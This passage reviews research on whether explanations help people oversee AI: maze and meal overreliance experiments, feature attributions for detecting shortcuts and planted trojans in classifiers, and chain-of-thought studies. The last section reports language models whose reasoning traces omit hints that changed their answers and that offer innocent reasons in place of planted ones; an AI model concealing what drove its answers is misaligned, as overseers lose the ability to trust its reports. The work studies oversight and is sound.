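A few experiments have found explanations that reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tried to produce this effect in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people who accept bad advice are often making a reasonable choice to save effort. Many people won't check advice if checking takes about as much effort as doing the task from scratch. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier than doing the task.

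To test this, the researchers used mazes with four possible exits, only one of which could be reached. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw a highlighted path to the exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The mazes were 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares.

When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted more wrong answers on the medium mazes than on the small ones. The highlighted path made no measurable difference at either size. On the large mazes it reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also raised accuracy. Tracing the highlighted path through a large maze is tedious, but much less so than solving the maze.

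The next experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right, up", which gave the same information but were harder to use. On medium and large mazes, participants who got the directions accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the path, and overall they did no better than people with no explanation. The researchers also tested an easier version, in which the path was coloured blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was tiny, and the blue line comes close to marking the answer as wrong, but the result suggests that people rarely follow advice they can see is wrong.

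In an experiment with 114 participants and 50-by-50 mazes, raising the reward for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. The lower reward may have been too small to justify tracing a path through the maze to check the AI's answer. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, a person who would otherwise always follow it could gain at most about a fifth of the reward per maze by checking. That is 10 cents at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one.

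In a final experiment, participants chose between working with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and working with its explanation for fewer credits. The credits they would give up measured how much they valued the explanation, and they valued explanations most when these saved the most work. They gave up about 17 more credits for highlighted paths on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for highlighted paths than for written directions.

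This success came on an artificial task. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed the explanations so that whenever the model's answer was wrong, the explanation contained a visible error. Real explanations do not guarantee this. They point out that feature attributions often give only a rough idea of how a model reached its answer and may reveal nothing about whether the answer is true.

### Making people think before they see the advice

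Designers can also show people the same explanation at a different time. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed an idea from medicine, where checklists and enforced pauses interrupt a doctor's first impression. They call such techniques cognitive forcing functions.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each one, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for flavour and carbohydrate as the explanation. On a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

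In the two ordinary designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. The three forcing designs made people click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or answer before seeing them and then revise that answer. Another group had no AI. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Ordinary display | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
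| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people's accuracy fell from 49% to 8% with the ordinary display. The forcing designs recovered nearly half of that loss, and the share of people who followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient fell from 64% to 48%. Overall accuracy barely changed, however. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the meals, the figures imply that accuracy on those meals fell from roughly 72% to 67%, as people also made less use of good advice.

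Whether the forcing designs are worth using depends on how bad the AI's mistakes are, but they probably are for an overseer whose job is to catch errors. People rated these designs as more complex, and they tended to perform worst on the AI's mistakes with the designs they trusted and liked most. On the meals that the AI got wrong, only people who enjoy demanding mental work improved significantly at the full decision, which included choosing the best replacement.

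Buçinca and colleagues compared ways of presenting the same AI predictions and explanations, and found that the presentation mattered a great deal. The experiment can't show whether the explanations themselves helped, because no group saw the AI's predictions without them.

### Does verifiability account for the pattern?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. On this view, most explanations disappoint because they describe how the AI reached its answer rather than helping the person verify it.

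In two of their examples, an AI highlights text to support its answer, but only one of the highlights lets the reader verify the answer. In the first, the AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that names the town, so the reader doesn't need to read further. In the second, the AI is asked whether a film review is positive. It says yes and highlights a passage praising the special effects. The passage is real and relevant, but the review ends by calling the film terrible, so a reader who checks only the highlight will be confident in the wrong answer. Checking the answer properly means reading the whole review, which is the original task.

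Mazes resemble the encyclopedia example because their solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Many other problems have this property, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Even a poor AI can be useful on such tasks. Fok and Weld imagine one that identifies images correctly only 10% of the time, but whose answers are always obviously right or wrong. A person who is 80% accurate alone could accept the AI's correct answers and do the rest unaided, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

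As evidence, they sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They judged that it did in five tasks, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, the pair did not beat the better of the two. The pair did beat both in the remaining three, which include Bansal and colleagues' review and law-school tasks, but it had also done so without explanations.

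The theory fits the results almost too well. Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were public, and some of their classifications are debatable. For example, a careful reader can demonstrate the answer to a law-school question, and the explanations in that study were arguments for an answer, yet the table lists them as not allowing verification. This may be justified, since Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the arguments were so complicated that checking them saved little effort. But unless researchers measure verifiability before seeing the results, they can make the theory fit almost any outcome.

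The maze experiments are better evidence, because the researchers controlled how hard the explanations were to check and registered most of their predictions in advance. They support the theory, but they also show that an explanation has to make checking the answer much easier than doing the task. People could in principle check the AI's answer using either a highlighted path or written directions, but only the path helped. On small mazes even the path didn't help, because people could easily find the exit themselves. Fok and Weld allow for much of this by treating verifiability as a matter of degree.

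The meal experiment shows that even this may not be enough. When the AI overlooked the main source of carbohydrate, people could have caught the mistake in seconds by comparing its list of ingredients with the photograph, where the missing food was plainly visible. Unaided people picked the right ingredient on about half of these meals, so many had the knowledge to notice the omission, but with the ordinary display only 8% got it right. They also had little reason to check, since the pay was fixed apart from a $3 prize for the top performer in each batch. People need a motive to check the AI's output, or a design that makes them stop and think.

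Verifiability also doesn't explain every gain in accuracy. In the hotel-review data described earlier, highlighting words raised accuracy even when the words were random, though nobody can verify from a few highlighted words that a review is fake. This is consistent with Fok and Weld's theory, which is about when a person and an AI together outperform either alone. Persuading people to follow a superior AI can raise their accuracy, but it can't make the pair outperform the AI. The theory is therefore best read as an account of when a person contributes something the AI lacks, as an overseer is meant to. It also helps explain Haag's small average. Haag included only feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, which rarely let anyone check an answer, so we can't conclude much from the average about explanations that do.

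The theory implies that an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. The maze and meal experiments illustrate this because their AIs were simulated. The highlighted path through the maze was useful even though it could not describe how a model had found the exit, since no model had searched the maze.

Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions. They say that faithful explanations may well help an overseer judge the model itself, either by debugging it or by predicting whether it will work elsewhere. For example, if a program diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, the patient may still have cancer, but the highlight is a good reason to investigate the program.

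## Using feature attributions to find a faulty model

A highlight outside the lung is useful only if somebody notices it and takes it as a sign that the model is faulty. Researchers have tested whether people do this by giving them a model with a known fault, along with explanations of its predictions, and seeing whether they reject the model.

The fault is often a shortcut, also called a spurious correlation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues give an example in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), in which an engineer receives a program that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The program has learned to look for a tag that a hospital prints on its images, so it will fail at hospitals that don't use the tag. If the engineer already suspects the tag, she only has to confirm that the program relies on it, which is much easier than discovering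 the flaw with no idea that anything is wrong.

### When people can see how the model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) report four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a formula simple enough to show participants in full. It used either two features of the apartment or eight, but both versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment. The two-feature version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only the predicted price.

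People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version. Following the model would have improved their estimates.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued it far too highly, because the formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and doesn't adjust for how few bedrooms there are. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices, closer to those in the rest of the United States.

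Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In their third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some participants got a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This relied on someone already knowing which apartments to flag. Seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the model if they didn't get the message. People who got it corrected the model more, and did about as well with the formula as without it.

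The formula was a completely faithful explanation, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the flaw by reading it. They saw that the formula overvalued extra bathrooms and designed the odd apartments to exploit this. They were looking for inputs on which the model would fail, whereas the participants were trying to price apartments.

### Data scientists with standard tools

The participants in those experiments were members of the public. In 2020, Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave a similar task to professionals (*Interpreting Interpretability*). Eleven data scientists at a large technology company examined a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each had one of two widely used tools. One was a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each feature so that users can plot each effect. The other, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction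 among the features.

The researchers had built in six common problems. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average in the data, as a careless analyst might when ages are missing. The model then predicted unusually high incomes for people aged 38. Four of the eleven participants questioned this. Another concluded that the spike made sense, writing, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

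Participants identified about two and a half of the six problems on average, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. How many people noticed a problem seems to have depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, ten of the eleven saw the problem. When they asked only how a feature related to income, between one and four people noticed the problem with that feature. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

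Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, which suggests that they paid some attention to the content. But they rated the model no less ready for use than the people who saw the correct charts did. Across the whole survey, only 18% gave it a low readiness rating.

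When asked what the score on a chart of a single prediction meant, 5.6% of participants described it accurately and another 16.4% gave a partly accurate answer. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. The study shows that professionals can be confident in a chart they have misread. Because every participant had a tool, it can't show whether the tools made people worse at finding problems.

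### Checking that an explanation depends on the model

Even someone who reads a chart correctly will learn nothing about the model if the chart doesn't depend on it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a test for this. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, usually shown as a heat map. The test has four steps:

1. Take a trained network and compute the saliency map for an image, such as a photograph of a bird.
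2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map for the same image again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until every weight in the network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

By the end, the network has lost everything it learned, so a faithful map should have changed completely.

The simplest method passed. This is the pixel-sensitivity method described earlier, which for an image *x* and an output *S* calculates:

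*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*

Guided backpropagation, a popular variant, calculates the same quantity but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. It failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without a trained model. People may have found them convincing because outlines of a bird look like a sensible explanation for the label "bird".

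Other methods produced maps that could easily mislead a viewer. One multiplies the quantity above by the brightness of the pixel. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels have the value zero, so their scores are zero whatever the weights are. The map therefore shows the shape of the digit even if the network is random. When the researchers compared how the maps ranked the pixels, counting positive and negative scores separately, the similarity to the original vanished almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, although a person looking at the maps could still make out the bird.

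In a further test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network did no better than chance on new images of digits, because there was no pattern to learn. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had learned to recognise digits.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing these tests as necessary for any explanation method. Passing isn't sufficient. A method that turned the weights into meaningless speckles would also pass, because the speckles would change with the weights.

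Whether a method fails the test may also depend partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation passed, as did the simple method. If an image contains only one object, maps of a trained network and a random one may both trace that object, so the test can't distinguish them. The paper still accepts that nobody should debug a model with maps that don't depend on it. Researchers still use the original test on newer kinds of network. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, the maps changed substantially when the weights did.

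### Testers who had to approve a model

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people played the part of quality testers at a company that sells programs for classifying animals. They saw photographs of dogs, the breeds the model predicted, and saliency maps from one of three methods, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

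The testers saw a working model and several faulty ones. One faulty model was trained on mislabelled photographs, one had random weights in its top layer, and one relied on the background instead of the dog. The testers also saw a model applied to breeds it had not been trained on.

Testers firmly rejected the models that gave wrong answers. The model trained on mislabelled photographs received median ratings of 1, 2 and 1 with the three kinds of map. But testers mostly said they rejected these models because the predicted breeds were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the maps. They would probably have rejected the models without the maps, although the study had no group without maps to test this.

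The model that relied on backgrounds was a better test of the maps because it can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model. Most testers said the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

In a separate test, the researchers trained a network on pictures of birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. It classified 97% of pictures correctly when they showed only the sky or the bamboo, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds, and its saliency maps did emphasise them. This is one of the clearer successes for feature attribution, and it indicates that the maps did not cause the testers' uncertainty. The testers' ratings show that people may see such evidence and still be unsure what to do about it.

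### Confirming a flaw and discovering one

The testers could see the suspicious backgrounds in the photographs. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues examined what happens when the person doesn't know what the flaw is. They added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images for a single category. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to a new image made the model switch its answer to that category more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

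They then measured how similar saliency maps were, on a scale where identical maps score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. For images with the tag, they compared the faulty model's map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On hand X-rays, the four methods' maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81. An engineer who suspected the tag could therefore find support for her suspicion if she looked at an image that contained it.

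But the maps also highlighted the tag when the model didn't rely on it. On dog photographs, the simplest method's maps scored 0.71 against the ideal map when the model was faulty and 0.76 when it was sound. Anyone who took a highlighted tag as proof of a fault would have wrongly judged the sound model faulty too. A better check is to remove the tag and see whether the prediction changes, which doesn't require a saliency map.

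A map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. The faulty model's maps of ordinary images differed from the sound model's, but an engineer has only one model, so she can't compare them. Even if she could, she couldn't tell from the difference that she should look for a tag. If one X-ray in 100 has the tag and she examines maps for 50 X-rays chosen at random, she has only about a 40% chance of seeing a tagged one, and she would still have to realise what the highlight meant. Blurred backgrounds were even harder to find, since the methods revealed them poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

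Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures how strongly a model's predictions depend on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. But it can only test concepts the user has thought of. When the researchers left out the tag, the results for the other concepts looked much the same for the faulty and sound models.

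The researchers also asked 200 people to rate models for classifying dog breeds, and warned some of them about possible spurious signals. One group saw saliency maps made with SmoothGrad, another saw TCAV results, and a third saw the training examples that most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median rating on the same five-point scale.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
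|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, people who used SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating one point below the sound one, while people without an explanation gave the two the same median rating. So these explanations seem to have helped people tell the models apart a little, though not enough to reject the faulty one. The warning lowered the TCAV users' median ratings of both models by a point, so it may have made them stricter without helping them tell the models apart any better. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

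*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader conclusion. It proposes a way to score how well every type of explanation reveals unknown shortcuts, and argues that some types may be effective. That would establish that an explanation contains useful information about the flaw, but people would still have to notice it.

### Clinicians with a biased diagnostic model

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in the medical journal *JAMA* in which the explanations exposed the model's flaw and participants had the expertise to recognise it. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw an AI model's predictions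 with image explanations, and 231 saw the predictions without them.

Some predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw this had a good reason to ignore the model.

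Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI and rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. A biased model's predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce this harm. Regulators had recommended explanations as a safeguard against such errors.

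The clinicians were asked to diagnose patients, not to assess the model. They might have noticed the bias if assessing the model had been their job. But in hospitals that rely on clinicians to catch a faulty model, the clinicians will usually be busy with a patient.

### Generating the inputs that expose a flaw

Feature attribution can only explain inputs that the overseer already has, while feature synthesis starts with a model's output, such as the label "bullfrog", and searches for an image that produces it. In a typical method, a program pastes a small patch into many photographs and repeatedly adjusts the patch until the model labels them all as bullfrogs. If the patch comes to resemble a smiley face, the model may have learned to associate smiley faces with bullfrogs.

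Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted this flaw and 11 others in an image classifier. Researchers call such a flaw a trojan, and the feature that activates it a trigger. Some triggers were patches, such as the smiley face. Some were everyday objects, such as a fork, which made the model label a photograph as a cicada. Others were styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, which made the model label any picture redrawn with it as ice cream.

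The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on an easy version of the task. They used images containing a patch trigger and measured how well each method highlighted the patch. Most of the methods did little or no better than an edge detector.

They then showed images from nine synthesis methods to 1,000 people, who had to pick each trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People did clearly better than that with the best methods, but no method led them to the right answer more than half the time. People who saw the images from all nine methods did best overall, though the difference was not statistically significant. No method worked for the style triggers.

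This is evidence that a tool can help people find a flaw without an example of it. But the researchers had already aimed each method at the label that the trojan produced, and the right answer was always among the eight options. Without this help, an auditor would have to search through the classifier's 1,000 labels and work out what each strange image depicted. Casper and colleagues add that models learn planted trojans unusually strongly, so real flaws may be harder to find.

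### Newer tools that suggest what to look for

More recent methods try to make flaws easier to discover by giving people a short list of possible ones, so that they only have to recognise a flaw rather than think of it themselves. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) starts with the parts of a recording that drove a classifier's decisions. Several AI models describe these parts in words, and a language model picks out the descriptions that recur. If a classifier is supposed to detect one sound but descriptions of another keep appearing in the list, a person can see the problem without listening to hundreds of clips.

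Counterfactual images can serve the same purpose. To explain why a classifier labelled a face "not smiling", a program changes the image until the label becomes "smiling". If it altered something other than the mouth, the classifier may be using a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) sets out what makes such images useful: ideally, each changes a single concept, and together they reveal every feature the classifier relies on. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.)

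*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses such pairs of images to correct a model. A person sees the original image and the altered one, and decides whether to add the altered one to the training data. To separate the effect of good judgment from that of extra data, the researchers included a control "teacher" that accepted or rejected images at random. In most of the experiments, however, the teacher was another network, trained on data from which the researchers had removed the shortcut. This network had in effect already learned to avoid the flaw, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether a person would spot it.

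Participants in the user study for *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) also had help. They looked through the concepts that an image classifier used and marked those that seemed irrelevant. They learned from the instructions what a shortcut is, with the example of a model that recognises wolves by the snow behind them, and that the models had this problem. Like the people whom Adebayo and colleagues warned, they knew about the problem in advance, so the study doesn't test whether anyone would have found the shortcuts unprompted.

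Bad explanations can still do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people studied a few of a classifier's decisions and then predicted its decisions on new images. Those who had seen uninformative explanations predicted less accurately than those who had seen none. They didn't see the classifier's answer, so they couldn't gain by following it more often, as the people who saw random highlights on hotel reviews could.

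## Reading a language model's reasoning before trusting its answer

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which people can read without learning to interpret a heat map. But these explanations argue for the answer, usually in fluent and confident prose, whereas a heat map only marks parts of the input. A model can explain a wrong answer as easily as a right one, and the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

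People often assume that a language model's explanations describe how it reached its answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT's help. Nine of them thought its explanations did this at least partly. Three participants, all of whom knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea.

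Unfaithful reasons can still help someone check an answer, as the maze paths did, but they can't show whether the model relied on something it should have ignored.

### What reasoning traces leave out

A model writes its reasoning trace before its answer, so the trace is a better candidate for a faithful explanation than reasons written afterwards. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested whether traces reveal what drove an answer. They added a line to multiple-choice questions, meant to sway the model, saying that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option.

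One question asked which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Without the added line, the model correctly chose the Mississippian culture, but it could switch to the Hohokam when the line favoured them. One trace openly deferred to the professor, while another just stated that the Hohokam were the temple-mound builders. A reader of the second trace would have found a factual argument and no sign that the added line had changed the answer.

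Chua and Evans kept only the questions on which a model switched to the suggested answer, then had another language model judge whether the reasoning trace acknowledged the influence. When the suggestion came from a professor, traces from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, acknowledged it 59% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary model built on the same base. R1's rate fell to 25% when the hint was a black square beside the suggested option. When a user asked "Are you sure?" and the model changed its answer, almost no trace from any model gave the question as the reason.

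Later work found large differences between models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models. Individual models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer will usually miss them.

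Whether a trace mentions the influence of a hint also depends on where the hint appears. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) tested 15 models with cues about which answer the user would prefer. In 12 of them, the trace was more likely to mention acting on a preference that the user's message only implied than on one that a tool's output stated outright. This is a problem for people who oversee AI agents, because agents read a lot of tool output and their actions take a lot of effort to check directly.

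Models can also give unfaithful reasons without a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate reached 13% for one commercial model but was only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1. The test detects unfaithful reasoning only when a model contradicts itself.

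Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace omitting a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that influenced a large network. They had three small models write many traces for each question. With the professor hint, one model had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for black squares or for hints in the question's metadata. They also replaced traces that omitted the hint with three dots. In many settings this changed more than a fifth of the answers, so those traces had influenced some of the answers.

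The objection is sound, but an overseer who reads one trace that doesn't mention the professor will miss the professor's influence, whether we call the trace incomplete or unfaithful.

Asking a model for its reasons afterwards can reveal less than reading its trace. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, had three models make lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a thought into the trace, written as if it were the model's own, giving a reason to leave out an expected item. For example, one said the list must leave out Einstein because he was human and the model hated humans. DeepSeek-R1 included the expected item in 99.7% of its lists without such insertions and in 26.4% with them. When the researchers asked why the item was missing, R1 gave the planted reason only 5.1% of the time, though it was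 visible in the trace. The models instead offered innocent reasons, such as wanting to cover a range of fields.

### Five ways to present an exam answer

Overseers often have to judge answers they couldn't have worked out themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether written reasons help them do this. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew the basics of these subjects, but most of the problems were too hard for them.

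Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. They earned 25 cents for every correct judgment on top of a $3 payment. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- **Answer only:** the problem and R1's answer.
- **Reasoning trace:** everything R1 wrote before answering.
- **Summary:** a short version of the trace, similar to what the largest AI companies show their users.
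- **One-sided explanation:** an argument that the answer is correct, written afterwards by another model, DeepSeek-V3.
- **Two-sided explanation:** DeepSeek-V3's reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might be wrong.

The last column of the table is the measure of discrimination described earlier, the gap between the two acceptance rates.

| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
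|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' table, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and practically the same share of the wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance of right and wrong answers was as large as the gap for people who saw two-sided explanations. The table therefore doesn't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether they are right or wrong, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference.

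The paper's own measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, leads to the same result. It was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer, 41.9% for those who saw the trace and 40.9% for those who saw both sides. It was also lower with summaries and one-sided explanations than with the answer alone. Only people who saw the one-sided explanation accepted wrong answers more often, by 3.8 points.

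The trace made people more inclined to accept the model's answers than the two-sided explanation did, but both helped them tell correct answers from incorrect ones about equally well. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (*d′*) was about 0.57 with the trace and 0.54 with the two-sided explanation, compared with 0.16 with the answer alone. The bias towards accepting was stronger with the trace (*c* = −0.39) than with the two-sided explanation (*c* = −0.19), which left it almost the same as with the answer alone.

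All of these differences are uncertain because the groups were small. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments (25 people times four answers). If *H* is the share of right answers accepted, *F* the share of wrong answers accepted and *n* the number of judgments behind each, the standard error of the gap is:

√[ *H*(1 − *H*)/*n* + *F*(1 − *F*)/*n* ]

For the trace, the standard error of the gap is √[0.75 × 0.25/100 + 0.54 × 0.46/100], or 6.6 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the 21-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 34 points. The range is about 7 to 34 points for the two-sided explanation and about −8 to 20 for the answer alone.

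The trace improved the gap by 14.8 points over the answer alone (range −4 to 34), and the two-sided explanation improved it by 14.6 points (range −5 to 34). These ranges combine the uncertainty in both conditions being compared. So the experiment can't rule out that neither helped. It also can't show which is better, since the difference between them could be almost 20 points either way. The real ranges may be wider, because these calculations treat the judgments as independent, although each person made eight of them and four of the eight problems were the same for everyone. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. They would have needed 80 to 90 people in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of this size.

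The participants' opinions did not match these results. After each problem, those who had seen reasons said whether the reasons had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. They rated the traces lowest, even though R1 wrote these while producing the answer, and preferred the one-sided explanations, which a different model wrote.

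But a trace can be informative even when people find it unhelpful. People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and only 35.6% of the time when they found it unhelpful. Their judgments were more often correct when they found it unhelpful (66.7% versus 55.8%). Palod and colleagues note that most answers with unhelpful traces were wrong. A confusing trace may therefore be a sign that the answer is wrong, and replacing it with a tidy explanation written afterwards would remove that sign.

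### Spotting a flaw in the reasoning

Participants in the exam study had little chance of checking the steps. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a task on which everyone has some competence. They showed 800 people a picture and a short description of someone's behaviour, along with a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and its reasoning. Each person saw only one case. The researchers started with sound reasoning and, in most cases, planted one flaw by removing an important step, making the reasoning contradict itself or adding a detail that wasn't in the picture or the description.

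Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the model with similar judgments.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

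In Park and colleagues' table, people noticed most contradictions and invented details in the model's reasoning, and they trusted the model less when these were present. The paper emphasises that people trust flawed reasoning, but these results are more encouraging. On flawed cases, people who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, compared with 3.12 for those who didn't. This doesn't prove that noticing the error lowered their trust, since people who disliked the verdict may have looked harder for mistakes.

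The main weakness was in spotting missing steps, which most people overlooked. Of the people who saw reasoning with a missing step, 27.5% both overlooked it and gave a high rating for agreement or trust. Some may have thought the step was too obvious to state, which isn't always a mistake. But readers have even less chance of noticing when a trace leaves out the professor's influence, because the remaining argument may be complete.

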